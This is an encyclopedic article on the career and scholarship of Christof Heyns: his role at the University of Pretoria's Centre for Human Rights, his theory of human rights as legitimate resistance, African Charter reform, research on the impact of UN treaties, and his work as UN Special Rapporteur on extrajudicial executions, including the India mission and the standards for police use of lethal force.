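# Christof Heyns: career and human rights scholarship

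## Pretoria, resistance to apartheid and the new constitution, 1985–2001

Christof Heyns (1959–2021) was a South African professor of human rights law who spent nearly all his career at the University of Pretoria. He directed the university's Centre for Human Rights from 1999 to 2006, was dean of law until 2010 and then led its Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa. He was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016. He sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2017 to 2020, where he worked on the right of peaceful assembly.

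A Special Rapporteur is an independent, unpaid expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on one subject or country. An extrajudicial execution is a killing by the state, or with its consent, without lawful judicial process. A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors whether states comply with one UN human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee is the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966. Treaty bodies examine states' reports and publish general comments, which are authoritative interpretations of a treaty right but do not bind states by themselves. Africa has its own system under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty that sets out duties of individuals as well as rights. The African Commission monitors the Charter, decides complaints and issues its own general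 comments.

### The founding of the Centre

Heyns began to practise law in the last decade of apartheid, the South African system of white rule and enforced racial separation. The University of Pretoria had close ties to the government, and on 4 April 1985 it gave an honorary doctorate to the president, P.W. Botha. Johann van der Westhuizen recalls in *The place of Christof Heyns in the history of the Centre* that anyone who wanted to bring a black speaker onto the campus had to apply for permission and state on the form whether the visitor would use the toilets.

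Van der Westhuizen, who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, was then a young law professor at Pretoria. He and Niek Grove, a colleague in contract law, discussed what they could do at a university that outsiders saw as one of apartheid's think tanks. Grove suggested a conference on a bill of rights for South Africa. The American embassy gave about R30,000, and the speakers included several future judges of the country's highest court. Conservatives considered a bill of rights dangerously liberal. Many on the left also distrusted the idea, because the government had taken an interest in "group rights" as a possible way to preserve white privilege under a new order. Young activists formed an "anti-bill of rights committee" that was vocal at the event. The conference also caught the attention of the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, and contact began.

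Van der Westhuizen's memoir gives inconsistent dates, placing the talk with Grove early in 1986 and the conference on 1 May 1985. The conference probably also took place in 1986, because the organisers first discussed a centre at a lunch a few days after it, and the faculty board approved the centre's constitution in 1986.

Heyns did not set up the Centre for Human Rights, although the obituary *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* (Bradlow and Viljoen, 2021) and the memorial volume *A life interrupted* (Viljoen, Fombad and colleagues, 2022) both call him one of its founders. Van der Westhuizen, the first director, remembers him as a former student who was then at Yale for a master's degree and followed events from there. Heyns sent him a letter with the phrase "the warning voice from Pretoria", an allusion to an article about Gustav Radbruch, the German legal philosopher who spoke out against Nazism.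 The career dates that Viljoen and colleagues give agree with van der Westhuizen's memoir. Heyns worked as a state advocate in Pretoria until July 1986 and joined the law faculty as a senior lecturer in August 1987. The Centre was still a club of unpaid volunteers when he joined, and he did a great deal to make it an institution, one whose moot court and master's programme later drew students from across the continent. One of his first acts was to persuade van der Westhuizen to drop the last word from its original name, the Centre for Human Rights Studies. Van der Westhuizen had included the word to make work that reactionaries regarded as activism look more or less academic.

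Heyns's family belonged to the Afrikaner establishment but was already at odds with it. His father, the theologian Johan Heyns, led the general synod of the Dutch Reformed Church from 1986 to 1990 and helped write the document in which the church, which had long defended apartheid, criticised it. A gunman killed Johan at home in 1994, and the police never caught anyone. While Christof was at Yale, he was offered money for information, an offer the security police also made to van der Westhuizen. Someone close to him advised him to take it, but he refused because informing would defeat the purpose of academic discussion.

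Some time after 1987, Heyns and van der Westhuizen, his head of department, were invited to meet Thabo Mbeki, the future president, and other ANC leaders in Harare, Zimbabwe. A senior figure in the Afrikaner hierarchy warned Heyns that the trip could damage his career. Heyns went, talked with future ministers, and ended up following Mbeki into a wedding party in a tent. The scene reminded him of the youth camps of his schooldays, where teachers had taught Afrikaner boys to crawl through long grass at night to prepare them for war with the ANC.

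After the government lifted its ban on the ANC in 1990, the Centre could openly invite ANC members to Pretoria, though this was not yet safe. When a student organisation brought Nelson Mandela to the campus, right-wingers stormed the stage and his guards hurried him away. Before Mbeki's visit, Heyns and van der Westhuizen met the right-wing students and promised them a chance to speak if they did not disrupt the event. The students burned ANC flags outside, came in at the end, and nearly all of them shook Mbeki's hand.

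### Human rights as legitimate resistance

Heyns received his doctorate in 1991 from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, with the thesis *A jurisprudential analysis of civil disobedience*. Ten years later, he presented "A 'struggle approach' to human rights" at a world congress of legal philosophers in Amsterdam. In both works he considered when a person who owes the state obedience may refuse it, and in the paper he developed his answer into a theory of what human rights are.

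Philosophers disagree about where human rights come from, but Heyns argued that, whatever their source, they act as a counterweight to the power of the state and of society. He therefore called human rights "the flipside of the coin of legitimate resistance", a phrase the legal theorist Karin van Marle quotes in *Struggle, refusal, narrative*. Heyns thought the concept potentially revolutionary because recognising a right marks a point at which people may resist. As evidence, he cited the fact that authoritarian governments everywhere clamp down on human rights organisations.

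Heyns said that this was not anarchism, because people have a general duty to obey the state and human rights norms are exceptions to that duty. He accepted the traditional view of a constitution as a social contract, in which people give up some freedom in return for protection, and he called human rights the contract's "escape clause". Since an escape clause makes sense only if the contract is worth keeping, the struggle approach endorses the state as an institution and permits disobedience only in extreme cases. The clause also gives other states and international bodies grounds for intervening in a country's internal affairs.

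Heyns linked human rights to resistance in a passage that Kapapelo quotes in *The promises and limitations of law in guaranteeing freedom in Africa* (2021). He held that the possibility of self-help lies behind every human rights claim if no reasonable alternative exists, and that self-help is legitimate only when it is the one remaining way to protect human rights. On this view, a tenant whom officials evict unlawfully has a right, but may not fight the officials while a working court can hear the case. Black South Africans in 1985 were in a different position, because they had neither a vote in national elections nor a bill of rights to invoke. Heyns associated Mandela's life with this theory.

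If rights are whatever people may legitimately resist for, and resistance is legitimate when it protects rights, neither term explains the other. Heyns turned to history to avoid this circularity. He held that legitimacy rests on beliefs that have stood the test of time, which one discovers by observing how actual struggles went and what people came to accept after them. He spoke of passion tempered by history. A 1998 article he wrote with his colleague Danie Brand, *Introduction to socio-economic rights in the South African Constitution*, already contains a brief version of the idea. It describes the great bills of rights as products of struggle, each a collective promise that the conditions behind the conflict will not return.

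African treaty law partly supports the theory. Article 20(2) of the African Charter gives colonised or oppressed peoples a right to free themselves by any means that the international community recognises, and Shannonbrooke Murphy calls it the only express right to resist oppression in international law. Heyns went much further, arguing that a conditional right to resist lies behind every human right. Kapapelo, a researcher at the Centre, has used the theory to argue for a right of revolution against governments that commit gross violations or international crimes. Kapapelo objects that African states' commitment to reject unconstitutional changes of government protects incumbents who hold power illegitimately. The argument for revolution is consistent with Heyns's theory as long as it keeps his condition that resistance be a last resort, without which the right to resist would override the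 duty to obey.

Van Marle, a professor at the University of the Free State, had criticised the struggle approach in a 2004 article. Van Marle argued, among other things, that Heyns wrote as if there were a single history with a single lesson, and that the history he used as a yardstick was mostly Western. This view of history was an odd fit for a congress whose theme was pluralism. It also left the theory closer than Heyns admitted to natural law, the older doctrine that rights follow from universal moral truths.

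The other objection was that if struggle counts only when it is legitimate, and ends when its gains enter a treaty, politics shrinks to what institutions already recognise. Van Marle drew on Hannah Arendt, who feared that attaching rights to politically passive people would misdirect resistance to totalitarianism, and on Julia Kristeva's idea that revolt never ends. A society that has put all its hopes in human rights may become complacent and stop arguing.

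In 2022, after Heyns's death, van Marle returned to the paper and softened this second objection after reading Heyns alongside the political theorist Bonnie Honig and the legal scholar Robert Cover. Honig reads Euripides' *Bacchae* as a story of refusal in which the women of Thebes refuse to work, leave the city to live differently, and then return to make demands of it. Honig thinks the return is essential, even though it fails in the play. Cover distrusted the state far more than Heyns did and thought that communities make law through the stories they tell, but he also hoped that resistance movements might force judges to face their commitments. Van Marle came to see Heyns's attachment to institutions differently, concluding that a struggle needs some institutional legitimacy to produce anything that lasts. Van Marle maintained the first objection, that Heyns relied on world events and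 grand narratives, whereas Honig and Cover looked to tragedy, myth and the everyday life of communities.

In Heyns's theory, resistance remains possible behind every right, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he brought politics to an end. But a test of legitimacy drawn from history depends heavily on whose history is used, and it favours old claims over new ones that have had no time to win acceptance. Heyns had made a version of this point himself a few years earlier, when he argued that South Africa's constitution had to be rooted in African soil if people were to see it as their own.

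### Two proposals for the 1996 Constitution

Negotiators drafted an interim South African constitution in 1993, and Heyns served on a committee of experts that identified old laws that could hinder free elections, from security legislation to the rules of traditional leaders. An elected Constitutional Assembly then wrote the final constitution between 1994 and 1996. Van der Westhuizen sat on the panel of experts that advised the Assembly, and Heyns put forward two ideas through him and the public hearings.

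The first was to include duties of individuals alongside their rights, as the African Charter does. Heyns wanted to use the language of duties to frame the limitation clause, which sets out when the state may restrict a right. The idea made little progress. Van der Westhuizen remembers that General Constant Viljoen, the leader of a right-wing Afrikaner party, praised the booklet that set it out, while another member of the panel said he would emigrate if the drafters adopted it. The proposal sounded too much like the opponents of human rights, who had insisted for years that people must first do their duty, for instance by working before they could expect a house. It also raised fears about well-publicised failures elsewhere in Africa.

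The second idea concerned socio-economic rights, such as those to housing, health care and water. The drafters were already arguing over whether to include them. As Heyns and Brand tell it, both camps appealed to the legitimacy of the new order. Supporters asked what freedom of expression could mean to someone dying of hunger. Opponents replied that promising houses the state could not afford would discredit every other right in the constitution, and they doubted that unelected judges should have a say over the budget. As a compromise, the Assembly allowed courts to enforce these rights, but for most of them it required the state only to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise them progressively.

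While others argued about courts, Heyns proposed that the South African Human Rights Commission work alongside them by requiring state bodies to report each year on what they had done to realise socio-economic rights. ANC politicians, now in government, resisted because they expected opposition parties and campaigners to use the Commission to embarrass them. Zak Yacoob, another adviser and a future Constitutional Court judge, told an ANC member of parliament that the party had to do something for poor people. The proposal became section 184(3) of the constitution, which covers housing, health care, food, water, social security, education and the environment.

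Heyns called this a domestic reporting procedure, and he took the model from the UN treaty bodies. It was meant to run as follows:

1. The Commission asks the relevant state bodies for their reports.
2. Non-governmental organisations send in "shadow" reports of their own.
3. The Commission compares the two and writes an independent evaluation.
4. Parliament receives the evaluation, and a dialogue follows between it, the Commission, the state bodies and the public.

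The purpose was both to allow outside inspection and to make officials examine their own policies, which they would have to do before justifying them. Heyns and Brand acknowledged that the only sanction was public shame.

In *Socio-economic rights in South Africa*, Brand, who helped to develop the procedure, sets out the advantages that Heyns claimed for it. A committee in Geneva reviews a country from far away and at long intervals, whereas a national commission knows the state's resources and problems, can continue the discussion from year to year, and represents the people to whom the state owes its first duty. Courts are also close at hand, but they decide only the complaints brought to them. In an early case, in 1997, an unemployed man asked the Constitutional Court to order kidney dialysis at the state's expense. The Court refused because the hospital had too few resources to treat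 everyone and had chosen its patients by fair criteria. Under a reporting procedure, a commission could go on to ask questions that the patient's claim left open, such as what the government planned to do about the shortage.

Heyns's practical conditions were that the Commission should avoid an adversarial relationship with state bodies, keep the burden on them light, coordinate the work with the reports South Africa already owed to international bodies, and involve non-governmental organisations early. For about five years the Centre and an institute at the University of the Western Cape advised the Commission on how to do this, but they disagreed with the Commission almost from the beginning.

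The advisers wanted to introduce the procedure in stages, but the Commission read the clause as requiring it to ask every relevant body about every listed right every year, and it tried to report on all the answers. It wavered over whether to judge the state's performance or simply collect information, and eventually leaned towards collecting. When state bodies were late, it issued subpoenas, which the advisers feared would damage its relationship with them. It also declined to publish the raw reports, saying the state had supplied them in good faith, so outside organisations could comment only once the Commission had its own draft.

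The Commission produced nine of these reports, covering 1997/98 to 2012/13. Brand found in 2022 that it had since continued to collect information from state bodies but had stopped publishing a general evaluation, instead issuing occasional short briefs on single topics such as a basic income grant. In Brand's judgement, the procedure petered out because the Commission had not followed Heyns's advice: it took on far more than it could handle and turned away the people who would have helped. Brand suggests starting again on a small scale, perhaps with one right, such as water, in the municipalities of one province.

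Brand gives this explanation as one of the advisers. Much of it is convincing, because the Commission had too few staff to read that much paper every year. But the clause does include the words "each year", and the Commission's reading of them was defensible. Brand also reports that state bodies became less able or willing to take part, which better management might not have fixed. A procedure that relies on shame needs officials to submit the evidence against themselves. When they did not, the Commission could either wait or issue subpoenas, and Heyns's model offered no good way to choose between the two.

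In April 2026 the Constitutional Court held in *South African Human Rights Commission v Agro Data CC and Another* that the Commission cannot issue binding directives after it investigates a complaint. The unanimous judgment, written by Nicholls (2026), arose from a complaint by farm residents who had lost access to borehole water. It concerned the Commission's power under section 184(2)(b) to take steps to secure redress for violations, and did not change the reporting duty in section 184(3).

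## African human rights law and the effect of UN treaties, 1992–2010

In the early 1990s, a lawyer who wanted to rely on the African Charter would have struggled to find out how anyone had applied it. The African Commission was based in Banjul, The Gambia, and little of what it decided became known elsewhere. Article 59 of the Charter kept the Commission's measures confidential until African heads of state agreed to their publication, and few people had internet access. Even in 2001, the printed collections of the Commission's decisions were hard to obtain and full of mistakes.

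Most scholars had a low opinion of the system. Olowu, in *The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, its regional system*, notes that critics repeatedly called the Charter a "paper tiger". Frans Viljoen, Heyns's doctoral student and his successor as director of the Centre for Human Rights, writes in *Trailblazer of institutional and normative pathways on the African human rights landscape* that Heyns put much of this pessimism down to ignorance, particularly among writers based outside Africa. The system's design also gave reason for pessimism. The Charter provided for no court, and the Commission's eleven members met twice a year for a few days. Heyns himself found it almost inconceivable that such a body could have much effect on a whole continent.

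### Building a field of study

Heyns began with a moot competition, in which law students argue an invented case at a mock hearing. The first African Human Rights Moot Court Competition took place in Harare from 11 to 13 September 1992. Teams came from 29 universities south of the equator, according to the Centre for Human Rights' *First African Human Rights Moot Court Competition*, and nine countries sent their chief justices or people representing them. Heyns designed the competition to simulate an African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which did not yet exist. States adopted the protocol creating the court in 1998, and it began work in 2006.

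Every team had to argue both sides of the case before the invented court under the African Charter, so students and the lecturers who coached them had to read the Charter and whatever they could find of the Commission's decisions. Heyns also hoped the event would change what African law schools taught and prompt discussion of a real court.

The competition opened to the whole continent in 1995, when 48 law faculties from 28 countries took part, according to the Centre for Human Rights' *Fourth African Human Rights Moot Court Competition*. By 2004 it drew 120 students from 62 universities, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fictitious facts, real issues* (2004). Viljoen, Kgomosotho and colleagues, in *Christof and mooting*, estimate that about 1,610 teams and 3,220 students had competed by 2021. The moot now bears Heyns's name, and the Centre for Human Rights' *35th Christof Heyns African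 Human Rights Moot Court Competition* (2026) lists 61 universities from 22 countries, roughly the same size as in 2004. For the final, the organisers combine universities from different countries into two joint teams. A French-speaking university from Burkina Faso and an English-speaking one from Ghana won together in 2026.

In 2000, the Centre added a master's programme in Human Rights and Democratisation in Africa with European Union funding. Its teaching centred on the African regional system. About 30 students from across the continent graduate each year, and Viljoen and colleagues put the total at over 600 by 2022. Graduates have chaired both the African Commission and the African Union's committee on children's rights. In 2021, they held three of the four most senior legal posts at the African Court. Some might have risen as far without the degree, but this small field had clearly begun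 to recruit from the programme.

From 1996 onwards, Heyns edited *Human Rights Law in Africa*, a series that collected treaties, Commission documents and commentary. He also co-edited French collections with P. Tavernier. With his doctoral student Magnus Killander, he edited a one-volume compendium of African Union documents that students still use. He was founding editor-in-chief of the *African Human Rights Law Reports*, which publish decisions, and helped to found Pretoria University Law Press. In 2001, he and Viljoen launched the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, saying they hoped it would contribute to "an indigenous African jurisprudence". Heyns and Killander later surveyed how international human rights textbooks treated Africa, because Heyns believed that they often neglected or misrepresented the African system.

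Heyns became dean of law in November 2006. In 2007, the faculty made the Centre a full academic department, which he had pressed for throughout his years as director. Pretoria held the first World Human Rights Moot Court Competition in 2009. Heyns had again based a competition on a court that did not exist, this time a world court of human rights, which still has not been established.

### The 2001 argument for reform

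In March 2001, the Centre held a conference to mark the Charter's twentieth anniversary. States had adopted the Charter under the Organisation of African Unity, whose rules were already under discussion because it was becoming the African Union. In "The African regional human rights system: In need of reform?", Heyns (2001) asked whether states should rewrite the Charter or leave the Commission to fix its problems through interpretation.

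There was a respectable case for leaving the Charter unamended. Every member of the Organisation had ratified it, and reopening the text might let some of them escape their obligations. The Commission was already correcting the worst defects, using articles that required it to draw on international law. Odinkalu (2001) took a similar view in *The role of case and complaints procedures*, treating reform as incremental and expecting much of it to come from the Commission's work on cases.

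Heyns leaned the other way, and his treatment of claw-back clauses shows why. Article 9(2) gives everyone the right to express opinions "within the law". Read in the ordinary way, this would let a government make it a crime to criticise the president and then answer any complaint by citing its own statute. The Commission avoided this result by ruling that "law" meant international law. Heyns called the move "creative, if somewhat desperate". He welcomed the outcome but thought that a text should mean what it says. To enforce article 9(2) against a government, a citizen would have to cite a little-known decision that contradicted the article's wording and did not bind the state as the Charter did. He also saw little point in translating the Charter into Africa's languages and popularising it while its wording misled people.

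Interpretation could not fix other faults. The Charter contained no right to privacy, no express rights to housing, food or social security, and little on women. It also had no general limitation clause, so the Commission had used article 27(2) as one. That article requires individuals to exercise their rights with due regard for others, collective security, morality and the common interest. Heyns noticed that it appears under the heading "Duties", and he suggested a new limitation clause based on duties, an idea that had failed in South Africa's constitutional negotiations a few years earlier.

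He then turned to the protocol for the African Court, which was not yet in force. It lets individuals and non-governmental organisations sue a state directly only if that state has made a separate declaration under article 34(6). Heyns predicted that most states would not make it. He wanted anyone who had been through the Commission to be able to go on to the court unless the state had opted out. The outcome has been worse than he predicted, since several states that made the declaration later withdrew it. Participants in the 2026 moot adopted a declaration calling for direct access to be restored.

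Heyns wanted to limit which treaties the court may apply. The protocol covers the Charter and any other "relevant" human rights treaty that the state has ratified, and leading commentators took this to include UN treaties. Heyns predicted that this reading would lead to "jurisprudential chaos", with each state held to a different set of obligations, and thought it would end even the pretence that Africa had its own conception of human rights. He proposed that "relevant" should mean only treaties that expressly gave the court a role. The wider reading prevailed, and Viljoen and Murray (2024), in *What a Difference do 20 Years Make?*, state that the court's jurisdiction extends to UN treaties.

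States filled one of the gaps Heyns listed with a separate protocol on women's rights, which was adopted in 2003 and came into force in 2005. He had also recommended a protocol as the best way to carry out a general overhaul, but that did not happen.

### Emergencies and the missing clause

The Charter also has no provision on derogation, the temporary suspension of a right in a declared emergency. A limitation, by contrast, restricts a right in ordinary times while the right remains in force. For example, a rule that keeps marchers off a motorway limits freedom of assembly, while a three-month wartime ban on all gatherings suspends it. The ICCPR and the European and American human rights conventions allow states to derogate on conditions, but not from certain rights, such as freedom from torture. An early draft of the African Charter had a derogation clause copied almost word for word from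 the American convention. Later drafts omitted it, and the surviving records contain no explanation.

The Commission read the Charter's silence on derogation as a prohibition. In 1995, it decided a complaint about killings and other grave abuses in Chad, where the government had offered only a blanket denial. It held that even a civil war could not excuse a violation, since the Charter gave states no power to derogate. Three years later, it ruled against Nigeria, whose military ruler, Sani Abacha, had suspended the constitution and dissolved the political parties by decree. It said that emergencies and special circumstances could not justify limiting rights.

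Heyns thought this firmness would backfire. In a real emergency, a state that must choose between obeying the Charter and surviving will ignore the Charter. The treaty then loses credibility and has no influence over which rights the state suspends, for how long, or how severely. Heyns saw a derogation clause as a restraint on governments because it sets the conditions for suspending rights. He wanted the Commission to reverse itself and apply the international rules on derogation until states could amend the text. As a fallback, the Commission might allow derogation only from rights that had claw-back clauses.

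Viljoen went back over the question in 2022 and distinguished four positions:

1. The Charter never permits derogation, as the Commission has held.
2. Emergency measures are a kind of limitation and must pass the same test of necessity and proportionality as any other.
3. General international law permits derogation where the Charter is silent.
4. States should amend the Charter and add a derogation clause.

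Viljoen doubts that the Chad and Nigeria decisions are as authoritative as lawyers take them to be. Neither government argued the point, and no plausible emergency clause would have excused what they did. He calls the rulings a "jurisprudence of exasperation", a phrase he takes from the South African judge Kate O'Regan, and thinks the Commission was sending African governments a political signal. The Commission repeated the signal in 2007, after security forces in Guinea had killed at least 129 people during a national strike. He considers the best defence of the ban on derogation to be political, because any permission to derogate invites abuse where rulers readily invent emergencies.

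Relying on general international law raises technical problems. The doctrine that lets a state escape a treaty when performance becomes impossible concerns the loss of a physical object, such as a river that has dried up. A fundamental change of circumstances is a more promising ground, but it has so many requirements that a state would have to meet much the same conditions as under an ordinary derogation clause.

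Viljoen prefers to treat emergency measures as limitations on rights. The Commission would then consider the importance of the right, the purpose of the measure, how far it restricts the right, and whether a less restrictive measure would work. The jurist Fatsah Ouguergouz objects that limitation and derogation clauses serve different purposes and that one cannot replace the other. The objection has force because the ICCPR never allows a state to suspend the ban on torture, while Viljoen's approach treats the special status of such a right as "an important factor" to be weighed with others.

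His figures also bear on Heyns's argument, which was a prediction made without examples. Almost every African state belongs to the ICCPR and must notify the UN when it derogates from that treaty. By the end of 2021, only seven had ever given such notice, four of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Heyns had assumed that governments would follow a lawful route if they had one, and mostly they have not. Even so, a derogation clause would let the Commission distinguish a government that suspends a few rights for a month from one that uses an emergency to destroy its opponents, whereas an absolute ban puts both in breach.

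An amendment to the Charter needs the approval of a majority of its states parties. In 2001 Heyns had hoped that the wide acceptance of human rights would lead to an amendment, but Viljoen thought the opportunity had passed. There had been coups in Sudan, Mali, Chad and Guinea since 2019. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political liberty, rated 20 African countries "not free" in 2021, up from 14 in 2006. The African Union's Executive Council had recently told the Commission to withdraw a non-governmental organisation's observer status, and the Commission had given in. In this climate, governments invited to rewrite the Charter might remove some of its protections. Viljoen looked instead to guidelines on states of emergency, which the Commission had asked one of its members in August 2020 to develop.

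### What UN treaties changed within countries

Heyns opened the 2001 article by saying that the ultimate test of a human rights system is the difference it makes to people's lives. By then, he and Viljoen were trying to apply a similar test to the UN. *The impact of the United Nations human rights treaties* (Heyns and Viljoen, 2002) reports that states had made almost 80 per cent of the possible ratifications of the main treaties. But nobody had systematically studied the treaties' effects within those states.

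They chose six treaties, on civil and political rights, economic and social rights, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, and children. They picked four countries from each of the UN's five regions and recruited researchers who lived there. The study covered the period from 1969, when the first of the treaties came into force, to 30 June 1999. They defined impact as any influence the treaties had in making their norms a reality, whether through constitutions, statutes, policies and court judgments or through campaigners, the press and universities.

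In a 2001 article quoted in Çalı's *UN treaty body views*, Heyns and Viljoen wrote that the treaty bodies' enforcement methods appeared to have had "a very limited demonstrable impact thus far". This was partly because procedures in Geneva were slow, recommendations were vague and follow-up was weak, but Heyns and Viljoen did not think that fixing these problems would be enough. They concluded that reformers had to "harness the treaty system to domestic forces", meaning the officials, courts, commissions and activists who could use a treaty in their own country.

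A second round, co-led by Rachel Murray of the University of Bristol, covered the next 20 years. Heyns was working on it when he died in 2021, and Viljoen and Murray finished the book, which came out in 2024. Turkey, Nepal and Poland replaced Iran, the Philippines and Romania, because suitable researchers were unavailable or the logistics were too difficult. Three newer treaties, on migrant workers, disability and enforced disappearance, brought the total to nine.

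| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1969 to June 1999 | July 1999 to June 2019 |
| Core treaties | 6 | 9 |
| Countries | 20 | 20, of which 17 were in the first study |
| Individual complaints procedures in force | 3 | 8 |

The second team defined its terms more closely. *Background information to country researchers* (Heyns, Viljoen and Murray, 2019), the team's instructions, separates material impact, such as a new statute or a payment of compensation, from symbolic impact, such as a change in how the public sees an issue. Researchers did not have to prove that a treaty caused a change. They could cite a law's preamble, an official's admission in an interview, or just the order of events. One example in the instructions is a committee recommendation in December followed by the recommended measures in April. That is thin evidence, since a government that acts within four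 months may well have been planning to act already. Researchers were also told to describe one or two clear recommendations in detail rather than attempt an overall count, so the findings illustrate well how influence works but do not give a reliable rate of success.

Viljoen and Murray acknowledge other limits. The sample of 20 countries out of 193 cannot support general conclusions, and it leaves out the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom. The influence of the treaty bodies is hard to separate from that of regional courts and other UN procedures. The study mainly tracks changes in law, policy and institutions and does not set out to measure whether people enjoy their rights more, so it falls short of the test Heyns set in 2001.

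It shows a system that handled much more business but had much the same difficulty getting results. All 20 states joined the disability convention, but only ten accepted the treaty on enforced disappearance and only seven the one on migrant workers. Reports also arrived later. Of the 17 countries in both rounds, four had average delays of more than three years per report in 1999, and at least seven did by 2019. Zambia's four overdue reports were a combined 19 years late.

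Complaints also increased. By mid-1999, the Human Rights Committee had found violations of the ICCPR in 108 cases against the 20 countries in the follow-up. Jamaica accounted for 77 of them and then left the procedure in a dispute over the death penalty. For the next 20 years, the book's regional figures add up to 205 such cases, although its summary table gives 285. A finding of violation is only a request for a remedy, and no central database shows how often states provide one. Çalı's review of later research suggests that they usually do not. She still sees promise in complaints, because one person's story can interest journalists and campaigners in a way that a general report cannot, and a national court can often grant the remedy itself.

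The country histories support the earlier conclusion about domestic forces. In 1999, Mexico had accepted none of the optional complaints procedures. It accepted seven after one-party rule ended and President Vicente Fox changed its foreign policy. Turkey joined the ICCPR and its companion covenant on economic and social rights in 2003, while seeking European Union membership. Egypt under Hosni Mubarak ratified most of the treaties at little risk, because it let none of the committees hear complaints from Egyptians.

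Heyns and Viljoen had proposed that each country set up a permanent body across government departments to write its treaty reports and act on the replies. The UN human rights office now promotes such bodies under the name National Mechanisms for Reporting and Follow-up. Two newer treaties go further by requiring domestic institutions. States that join the protocol on preventing torture must create a national body to inspect places of detention, and those that join the disability convention must have an independent domestic body to monitor it.

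## UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, 2010–2016

Before becoming Special Rapporteur on 1 August 2010, Heyns had spent years studying how little UN procedures changed within countries. His new role also relied on weak procedures. A Special Rapporteur can publish thematic reports, visit a country if its government agrees, and write to governments about particular killings or impending executions, but states do not have to act on any of this. In 2014 Heyns was still asking Iran, Iraq, Madagascar, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to let him visit.

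Heyns took over from Philip Alston, an Australian professor of international law who had already reported on targeted killing and robotic weapons. Agnès Callamard, a French human rights expert, succeeded Heyns in August 2016. Alston and Heyns worked from the same rules on the use of force. *Alston and Heyns on Unlawful Killings* (2021) arranges excerpts from their reports by subject.

### The visit to India

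In 2011 India issued a standing invitation to all the Human Rights Council's thematic experts, and Heyns was the first to use it. He visited from 19 to 30 March 2012 and met officials, lawyers, witnesses and families of the dead. Officials in Gujarat cancelled their meetings with him at the last minute. Some of the campaigners he met later reported that the authorities had intimidated them for meeting him.

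A large part of Heyns's *Mission to India* (2013) concerns "fake encounters", in which police or soldiers shoot a suspect and then arrange the scene to look like a gunfight the suspect started. The security forces write the first official account, and often nobody disputes it and the case closes quickly. India's National Human Rights Commission counted 2,560 deaths in encounters with the police between 1993 and 2008, and regarded 1,224 of them as fake. In April 2010 soldiers in Kashmir killed three young men and described them as terrorists. The men turned out to be missing villagers. Someone had allegedly sold them to members of the army, who could claim awards for such killings. The criminal case was still pending when Heyns reported.

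Heyns also criticised the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act of 1958. In an area that the authorities have declared "disturbed", the Act allows an officer to shoot to kill anyone who is breaking a law or order, if the officer thinks this necessary for public order and has given whatever warning seems due. Prosecuting a soldier for acts under it requires the central government's permission, which is rarely given. Heyns thought these powers wider than a state of emergency would allow, because even in an emergency a state may not suspend the right to life. A committee the government appointed in 2004 had recommended repealing the Act. Heyns also recommended repeal and proposed a commission of inquiry into extrajudicial executions, according to *Special Rapporteur Expresses Concern About Extrajudicial Executions in India*.

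In its comments on *Mission to India*, the Government of India (2013) took offence at Heyns's remark that he was unclear how the Supreme Court had concluded in 1997 that the Act should be upheld. The government called this "gross disregard" for the Court. It also complained that he had repeated allegations without checking them with the authorities or giving enough detail for anyone to verify them. Heyns had cited at least 100 deaths at demonstrations in Jammu and Kashmir in 2010. The government replied that there had been 2,241 demonstrations that year, that 4,490 police and other security personnel had been injured in them, and that investigations into the deaths were under way.

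The complaint about unverified allegations has some weight, since a twelve-day visit leaves little time to check them. But the figures on fake encounters came from India's own commission, and the government disputed neither those figures nor the number of deaths in Kashmir. The government's defence of the Supreme Court also did not answer the criticism, because a law can be constitutional in India and still break international law. Amnesty International welcomed India's cooperation with the visit but was disappointed by the hostile parts of India's remarks to the Council. Heyns published a follow-up report in 2015. In Open Nieuwsbank's *India must act on UN expert's call for justice for unlawful killings* (2015), a campaigner hopes that "this time" the authorities will be more willing to act.

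### When the police may kill

The Indian Act is an extreme case of a fault Heyns found in many countries. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2011), he examined the law on lethal force at demonstrations in 76 countries and concluded that much of it fell short of international standards. His 2014 report, under the same title, extended the survey to police use of force in general and to the laws of 146 countries. In it he cited an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people in 2011, about one in 25 of the world's violent deaths.

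The ICCPR forbids states to take life "arbitrarily", and Heyns set out the conditions a killing must meet to avoid being arbitrary. Suppose a police officer sees a man climb out of a shop window at night with stolen goods. The man ignores a shouted warning and is too far ahead to catch. The officer first needs a published law that authorises force. The force must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work. If the aim is simply to stop the thief, shooting him may well be necessary in this sense.

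Shooting a fleeing shop thief is unlawful even if nothing else would stop him, because it is disproportionate. Heyns compared necessity to a ladder that an officer climbs from persuasion towards firearms, and proportionality to a scale that fixes how high the officer may go. Only the protection of life or limb can justify lethal force, so the officer may not shoot to protect the shopkeeper's property, even if the thief escapes. If the thief turned and aimed a gun at a passer-by, the officer could shoot because the threat would be immediate, which for Heyns meant "a matter of seconds, not hours".

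Heyns called this the "protect life" principle and based it on Principle 9 of the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), which is not a treaty but which courts and governments widely treat as an authoritative statement of the law. When he quoted Principle 9, Heyns left out the part that lets officers use firearms to arrest a person who poses a grave threat to life and resists, or to prevent that person's escape, even if the threat is not immediate. The omission does not undermine his rule on intentional killing, which rests on the principle's last sentence. That sentence permits such killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". But the omission makes the law on shots meant to wound or stop someone seem simpler than it is.

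The duty to protect life also applies to the planning of an operation, well before anyone uses force. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, honestly but mistakenly believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, since they could have arrested the three on arrival, but it did not fault the soldiers for acting on their belief.

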